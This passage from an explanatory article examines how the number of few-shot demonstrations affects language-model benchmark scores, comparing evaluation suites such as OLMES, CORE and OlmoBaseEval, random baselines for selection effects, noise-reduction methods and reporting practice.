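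Averaged over all models, collections and ways of answering, the rank correlation rose from 0.603 with no examples to 0.646 with one per level, then fell to 0.640 with two and 0.634 with three. One example per level raised it by 0.080 when models answered directly, but by 0.016 when they used their built-in reasoning. Thieffry and Martinc conclude that an example partly substitutes for reasoning when a model ranks texts. The difference was much smaller for exact levels, where the gains were only about 1.3 times as large with direct answers as with reasoning.

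The gap between the average gains of 0.080 for direct answers and 0.016 for reasoning is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the two averages cover different models, since not all of them have built-in reasoning. A large part of the gain for direct answers also comes from a single collection, on which Gemma 3 27B's correlation rose from 0.147 to 0.572. GLM-4.7-Flash gained only 0.005 on average when answering directly, less than the average gain for models that reasoned.

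The results also vary between runs. Thieffry and Martinc repeated one configuration, which used reasoning and one example per level, on different hardware and with a different context length limit. In the repeat run, 23% of the predictions changed and the correlation moved by 0.122. Averaging over configurations reduces this noise, but a gain of 0.016 is still hard to distinguish from zero.

Long examples can also make a prompt so long that the program cuts off part of the text the model has to judge. This happened in at least one prompt for 25% of Newsela texts, but not on WeeBit, which has the shortest texts. The average correlation on Newsela fell steadily from 0.797 with no examples to 0.751 with three per level, while on WeeBit it rose from 0.553 to 0.642. Some of the decline on Newsela may therefore come from missing text.

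### Over-prompting and many-shot results

*The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025) uses "over-prompting" to mean a decline in performance caused by too many examples. The researchers gave seven tuned models up to 160 examples and asked them to classify software requirements. The PURE dataset labels each requirement as functional, meaning it describes what the software must do, or non-functional, such as a requirement about speed or security.

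| Models | Change on PURE as examples increase |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 4B | Best at about 5 to 20 examples, then a gradual decline |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Improves, then levels off |
| Mistral 7B | Keeps improving |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Declines from the start |

For these curves, Tang and colleagues chose the examples worded most like the test requirement. As they added examples, they had to use less similar ones, so the decline may come from worse examples and not just from longer prompts. Adding unrelated text of the same length would help separate the two causes.

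Malformed answers also caused some of the decline. When the task had many classes, Llama 3.2 3B tended to assign several classes to one requirement, and its performance fell sharply beyond 80 examples. DeepSeek-V3 still improved between 120 and 160 examples on the same task, so no single limit applies to all models.

Tang and colleagues also relabelled one dataset to match a newer version of the software standard that defines the classes. All seven models then reached their best scores with fewer examples. Tang and colleagues suggest that the new labels were closer to what the models had learned in training, which would leave the models less to learn from the examples. But the relabelled version also had nine classes instead of 12, so the task may simply have become easier.

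Demonstrations still help much newer models when the task depends on a pattern that exists only in the prompt. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tests this with a puzzle in which fruit words stand for positions on a graph, and the model must name the word two steps to the right. Models received 0, 2, 8 or 32 demonstrations and could not write out their reasoning. GPT-6.1-Terra, a recent OpenAI model, exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 demonstrations. Scores were clearly lower in a control version with shuffled sequences, so the models were not just using the examples to eliminate wrong answers.

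### Shot counts in current practice

For a few years, developers also reported few-shot scores for tuned models, with varying numbers of examples. Somani (2024) listed reports that used three examples for DROP, four for MATH, eight for a multilingual arithmetic test and 11 for GSM8K. According to Lambert, Tülu 3's developers still mixed zero-shot and few-shot tests in the summer of 2024, but by early 2025 zero-shot prompts had become standard for tuned models. In the 2026 lecture, Lambert calls few-shot prompts for these models very rare, except in tests of in-context learning.

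Base models still get demonstrations. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a November report from the Russian company Yandex on its open base model, uses these settings:

| Type of test | Demonstrations |
|---|---|
| Most tests of knowledge, exams and mathematics | 5 |
| CultCat, a Russian-language knowledge test | 4 |
| Programming tests in the main comparison | 1 |
| Hardest mathematics and programming problems | 0 |

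Yandex's developers give models no examples for the hardest problems because examples can limit how long a model reasons. On MATH-500, an easier test, scores generally rose when the examples had longer worked solutions. Base models often make formatting mistakes without examples, so on most of the hardest tests the developers let each model try a problem 8 or 32 times and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds.

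Yandex also reports results on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, under both approaches. These scores allow one attempt per problem.

| Base model | One demonstration | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| AliceAI-Foundation | 50.5% | 60.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 50.4% | 51.9% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 50.4% | 34.7% |

The three models are practically tied with one demonstration but 26 points apart without any. The zero-shot test also used random sampling and a repetition penalty, so the prompt isn't the only difference between the two tests. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 38.1% with one demonstration, but its scores on the zero-shot reasoning tests stayed near zero under every setting Yandex tried. The zero-shot version therefore partly measures whether a base model has learned to write a complete solution without an example, which depends on how much reasoning text its developers included in training.

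## Choosing a shot setting for an evaluation

Yandex chooses a shot count test by test. Three widely used benchmark collections for base models follow more general policies. Gu and colleagues' OLMES standard uses five demonstrations for every task. CORE, from the DataComp-LM project, fixes a count for each task. OlmoBaseEval, which the OLMo 3 developers built to guide their own decisions, uses the same count across a family of similar tasks where possible.

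| | OLMES | CORE | OlmoBaseEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 10, all multiple-choice | 22 | 43 |
| Shot counts | 5 | 10 for fourteen tasks, 0 for seven, 3 for one | 5 for most question answering, 4 or 8 for mathematics, 3 or 0 for programming |
| Main aim | Scores that different teams can compare | Low-variance results from small models | Decisions at each stage of training |

### Five demonstrations for every task

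Llama 3 8B had two published scores on 25-shot ARC-Challenge, 60.2% with the cloze formulation and 78.6% with the multiple-choice formulation. Gu and colleagues wrote OLMES to prevent this kind of confusion by fixing every detail of the prompt. Under OLMES, evaluators run both formulations and keep the higher score.

To choose the demonstrations, Gu and colleagues read each task's training questions in batches of ten. They skipped ambiguous questions, looked for varied topics and balanced the answers, so that a prompt would not contain four As and one B. Balancing the answers guards against majority label bias. They stopped at five demonstrations partly to limit computation.

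They also tested how much the choice of demonstrations still mattered. For five models and three tasks, they replaced three of the five demonstrations with others chosen by the same rules. Scores moved by 0.8 points on average and by 2.6 at most. These small changes are reassuring, though the old and new sets shared two demonstrations. Minor changes to the prompt's wording could still reverse small gaps between models. On ARC-Easy, Gemma 2 2B led Llama 2 7B by 0.3 points with the standard prompt but trailed by 1.2 after such changes.

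Gu and colleagues say that using more than five shots generally makes no meaningful difference to scores. They cite the GPT-3 paper and the Mosaic study but did not test this themselves. GPT-3's main results compare zero shots, one shot and one larger number of shots for each task, and the Mosaic study's plots stop at ten shots. However, Gu and colleagues list 25-shot ARC-Challenge scores from Hugging Face's leaderboard, which we can compare with their own five-shot scores. Both columns below use the cloze formulation and the same length correction.

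| Model | 5 shots | 25 shots |
|---|---|---|
| RPJ-INCITE-7B | 43.5% | 46.3% |
| MPT-7B | 46.3% | 47.7% |
| Falcon-7B | 47.4% | 47.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 52.0% | 53.1% |
| Llama 2 13B | 57.1% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.4% | 60.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.2% | 60.0% |

The 25-shot scores are 1.4 points higher on average, but 20 of the 21 pairs of models keep their order. The exception is Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which are only 0.2 points apart at 25 shots. The leaderboard did not use hand-picked demonstrations, and its prompts may have been worded differently, so the extra shots may not explain the whole gain. Five demonstrations seem to be enough to rank models on a familiar task like this one.

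A small number of demonstrations can be too few for tasks where the model has to work out a rule from the prompt. In ICLEval's format-checking task, two Llama 2 models did no better than chance with six demonstrations but were almost perfect with 12. More demonstrations can also favour one model design over another. *SMELT* compares ordinary models with models that run their middle layers twice, at equal compute. The advantage of the second design grows with the number of demonstrations, so a five-shot test alone would not show this growth.

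### A fixed count for each task

Li and colleagues do not explain the individual shot counts in CORE. Their suite builds on the Mosaic team's evaluation software, so some of the counts may come from there. LAMBADA, for example, is zero-shot in CORE, and Barton found that models did best on it without demonstrations. StrategyQA appears only in Li and colleagues' larger collection of 53 tasks. They run it with ten demonstrations, although the Mosaic team had found that its zero-shot scores rose with compute.

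The evidence for CORE as a whole is good. Li and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on three corpora, using five combinations of training settings. CORE ranked the corpora in the same order every time, which would happen by chance once in 1,296 tries. But every run used the same shot counts, so the experiment cannot show that these counts are better than others.

HellaSwag appears twice in CORE, once with zero demonstrations and once with ten, which doubles its weight. Comparing the two scores can show whether demonstrations help some models more than others, but only if developers report them separately. If one model scores 60% with zero demonstrations and 70% with ten, and another scores 65% both times, their averages are equal even though each model leads in one setting.

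Some of the other tasks are very small. Repeat Copy Logic, in which the model follows instructions about copying text, has 32 questions. Answering one more of them correctly raises CORE by 0.14 points, over 100 times as much as answering one more HellaSwag question correctly at both shot counts.

CORE is still in use, and *MoME* (2026), a paper on model design, lists the same shot counts. But two CORE scores may not be comparable if the teams ran the tests differently. Fu and colleagues draw new demonstrations for each question, using a random seed tied to the question's number, so every model sees the same demonstrations for a given question and the score averages over many sets of demonstrations. To save time during training, they use at most 500 questions per task. At 50% accuracy, this raises the standard error on HellaSwag from about 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points.

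*Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports an average over 18 of the tasks, because an error left four without results. It also replaces negative centred scores with zero, which favours weak models. On COPA, which has 100 two-option questions, random guessing gives a centred score with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. Replacing negative scores with zero raises that mean to about 4 points.

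### Separate suites for small and large models

The OLMo 3 developers compared training data using models with at most one billion parameters, and found that most of their tests were too hard for these models. They built an Easy suite for small models and a Main suite for larger ones. The Main suite measures whether answers are correct. The Easy suite measures how much probability a model gives to a known correct answer, and it distinguished between models with as few as 190 million parameters.

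The two suites mostly use the same shot counts. ARC, for example, has five demonstrations in both, and only the scoring method changes. The developers checked that small models' rankings on the Easy suite agreed with those on the Main suite. This agreement supports changing the metric as models grow, but it provides little evidence about whether the shot count should also change.

Their signal-to-noise analysis also led them to replace samples of 1,000 questions with full test sets where they could. OLMES limits large tasks to 1,000 questions because prompt formatting usually causes more variation than sampling. That is reasonable for a single score, but when two checkpoints are compared on the same prompts, part of the formatting effect cancels out, so extra questions help more.

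### Should the count with the steadiest rise win?

None of the three policies requires a developer to compare shot counts for each task. The Mosaic team did compare them, and chose default counts based on how strongly and steadily scores rose with compute.

1. Extra training makes a model better at the ability the task tests.
2. With a suitable prompt, the score rises as that ability improves.
3. If scores rise steadily at one shot count and not at another, the first count measures the ability better.
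4. The same count will work well for the models a developer compares later.
5. The difference between the counts is too large to be luck.

The method takes little extra work because a developer can use checkpoints from earlier runs and does not need an independent measure of which model is better. It can also reveal a serious problem, such as a test on which longer training appears to make models worse.

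The first premise is reasonable for school science but not for every benchmark. The 53-task DataComp-LM collection, for example, includes BBQ, which tests for social bias, and training on more web text does not necessarily make a model less biased. If a developer picks the shot count at which BBQ scores improve most steadily, the scores may suggest progress that has not happened. Even on an ordinary task, a drop in the score may be a real effect of the training data.

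The third premise can fail because a longer-trained model may also be better at using few-shot examples. Suppose two checkpoints know the same amount of science, but only the later one can match an answer to its letter after seeing five examples. The five-shot multiple-choice score rises while the zero-shot score stays flat. The rise reflects a real improvement in using examples, but it isn't a reason to prefer the five-shot test for measuring scientific knowledge.

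A single shot count may not suit every checkpoint or model. Gu and colleagues followed a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model through training and found that multiple-choice MMLU became a better guide than cloze MMLU only after about 400 billion tokens. If the best formulation can change within one run, the best shot count may change too. A count that suits checkpoints from one run may also be poor at separating models trained on different corpora.

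A strong negative trend is a good reason to investigate a shot count, but evaluators have little reason to switch counts for a slightly smoother curve, especially if they have already tried several.

### How much luck can add

Anyone who tries several shot settings and keeps the best one will tend to pick a lucky result. In *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, Yauney and Mimno (2024) calculate the size of this effect for accuracy using a maximum random baseline, which is the expected accuracy of the best of several random guessers.

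Suppose a test has n questions, each guesser has a probability p of getting any one of them right, and an evaluator tries t settings. The probability that one guesser gets at most k questions right is

F(k) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions from n. The best of t independent guessers gets at most k right only if all of them do, which has probability F(k)ᵗ. The chance that the best score is exactly k is therefore F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ, and the expected best accuracy is

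(1/n) Σ k [F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ], summed over k from 0 to n

with F(−1) equal to 0.

A model that guesses at random on 100 two-option questions has a 93.3% chance of getting 57 or fewer right. If it guesses independently in each of ten settings, such as five shot counts with two demonstration sets each, the chance that it gets 57 or fewer right in all ten is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%. So about half the time, its best score is at least 58. Averaging over all possible best scores gives an expected best accuracy of 57.7% (Yauney and Mimno give 57.5%). An evaluator who compares the best setting with 50% could easily mistake guessing for ability.

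| Settings tried | 100 questions | 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 5 | 55.8% | 51.8% |
| 10 | 57.7% | 52.4% |

The same formulas give the probability of reaching a particular score by guessing. A single guesser scores 60% or more on the 100 questions 2.8% of the time, but the best of ten does so 25% of the time. Keeping the better of two formulations, as OLMES does, has a smaller effect. With 1,000 four-option questions, it would raise a guesser's expected score by about 0.8 points if the two results were independent.

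Yauney and Mimno tested six models with about seven billion parameters on 16 tasks, with one, two and four demonstrations. They compressed the models' weights to make the tasks harder. For each of the 288 combinations, they tried up to 200 different prompts and kept the best score. This score was above ordinary chance in 255 cases, but in 56 of those (22%) it did not exceed the maximum random baseline.

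They then chose the best prompt on 75% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The stricter baseline produced fewer false predictions that a prompt would beat chance on the new questions. Its overall accuracy was slightly lower (79% versus 82%) because it also ruled out some prompts that did beat chance. It is therefore most useful when a false success would cause serious problems.

The formula assumes the settings give independent results. Real prompts share a model and a set of questions, so their scores are usually correlated, and ten settings may give fewer than ten independent chances. The baseline accounts only for random guessing. If 60% of the answers are "yes", a model that always says "yes" scores 60% without any ability to do the task.

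Models well above chance beat the baseline easily, but picking the best shot setting still inflates their scores. Picking the shot count with the steadiest curve also selects for luck, as the calculation for the Mosaic study showed.

### Other ways to reduce noise

Besides changing the shot count, evaluators can make a task more useful by averaging over several demonstration sets or by using one of the three other methods that Heineman and colleagues tested.

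| Method | What it reduces | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous metric | Information lost by marking answers only right or wrong | Little for tasks with a known correct answer | May improve when accuracy does not |
| Averaging checkpoints | Temporary rises and dips | One evaluation per checkpoint | Leaves the effect of the prompt |
| Dropping noisy subtasks | Noise from unreliable parts of a benchmark | None, and it saves computation | Narrows what the benchmark covers |
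| Several demonstration sets | The effect of one particular set | Up to one evaluation per set | Leaves checkpoint noise |

The continuous metric is bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(correct answer) / length of the answer in bytes

A lower number of bits per byte is better. If a model gives the nine-byte answer "dry palms" a probability of 1/64, the result is 6/9, or 0.67 bits per byte. If the probability doubles to 1/32, the result falls to 0.56. Accuracy would change only if this improvement changed which answer the model ranked first.

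The metric helped most on tasks that small models can hardly solve. On Minerva MATH, it raised the signal-to-noise ratio of one-billion-parameter models from 1.9 to 88.6, and decision accuracy when going from 150-million-parameter models to one-billion-parameter models rose from 51% to 90%. HellaSwag's decision accuracy rose from 74.3% to 95.3%. Overall, 90% of the benchmarks improved, but PIQA's decision accuracy fell from 73.3% to 72.7% even though its signal-to-noise ratio doubled.

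These comparisons rank the small and large models by the same metric, so bits per byte can have high decision accuracy without predicting which large model will answer more questions correctly. Suppose the probability of the correct answer, "dry palms", doubles from 1/64 to 1/32, while that of the wrong answer, "wet palms", rises from 1/128 to 1/16. Bits per byte improves, but the model now picks the wrong answer. Reporting both measures is safer. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), for example, reports CORE accuracy alongside the average log-probability of correct answers.

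Averaging the scores of final checkpoints had a smaller effect. With bits per byte as the metric, it raised decision accuracy for the average of all 30 tasks from 68.9% to 71.3%. Heineman and colleagues write that all but two tasks improved, but their table shows drops of at most 0.9 points on five. The method needs no extra training if the developer has saved the checkpoints.

Dropping subtasks can help even though it leaves fewer questions. Heineman and colleagues ranked MMLU's 57 subjects by signal-to-noise ratio and found that the best 16 gave a decision accuracy 2.6 points higher than the full test. Of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors, ten were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. Chance would give about seven, so this is only weak evidence that the method finds faulty questions. Dropping subjects also changes what the benchmark measures, and a subset chosen on one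 group of models may have done well partly by luck.

The best method depends on where the noise comes from. In the earlier invented example, two models shared one demonstration set, and the worse one scored higher 22% of the time. Averaging scores over five checkpoints with independent noise would reduce this to 18%, averaging over ten demonstration sets to 10%, and doing both to about 2%. Doing both takes 50 times as many evaluations, although randomly pairing questions with demonstration sets can reduce the compute needed.

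### Choosing on one group of models and checking on another

To find out whether a shot count is really better, a developer needs to test it on models that were not used to choose it. The procedure below combines this check with the methods above.

1. Decide what the task must separate, such as corpora at one billion parameters or neighbouring checkpoints. Set aside tasks on which there is no good reason to expect better models to score higher.
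2. Choose a few shot counts in advance, for example zero, five and ten, and use the same wording and formulation for each. Make one of them the default.
3. Prepare several label-balanced demonstration sets for each count and give the same sets to every model.
4. Score a first group of models that differ in the way that matters. Include several late checkpoints of each.
5. For each count, calculate the signal-to-noise ratio from scores averaged over the demonstration sets. Use the trend with compute as a warning sign, not as the only criterion.
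6. Switch from the default only if another count is clearly better across most of the demonstration sets.
7. Fix the choice, then score a second group of models from different training runs. If the chosen count does not beat the default there too, return to the default.
8. Repeat the check when the models become much larger or the training data changes a lot.

Holding back some questions, as Yauney and Mimno did, is also useful because it shows whether a choice carries over to new questions. The second group shows only whether it carries over to new models. Developers can also hold back whole tasks. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on OLMo 2, includes results on tasks such as GSM8K and TriviaQA that the model's developers did not use for any decisions during development.

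Readers can judge a choice of setting only if they know how many others the evaluator tried. Yauney and Mimno looked at 20 conference papers on in-context learning from 2023. Three said that they reported the best result from several prompts, and only one of those gave the number of times it had used the test questions. A few-shot result should come with:

- the shot count, the formulation, any length correction and the exact prompt
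- how the evaluator chose and ordered the demonstrations, and whether every model received the same ones
- the number of demonstration sets, with each model's score on each set
- the number of questions, the chance level, and any missing tasks or clipped scores
- for generated answers, the share from which the program could not extract an answer
- the checkpoints behind each score and the variation between them
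- every shot count and prompt the evaluator tried, and the rule for choosing among them
- the maximum random baseline, if the score is the best of several and close to chance
- which models the evaluator used to choose the setting and which to check it
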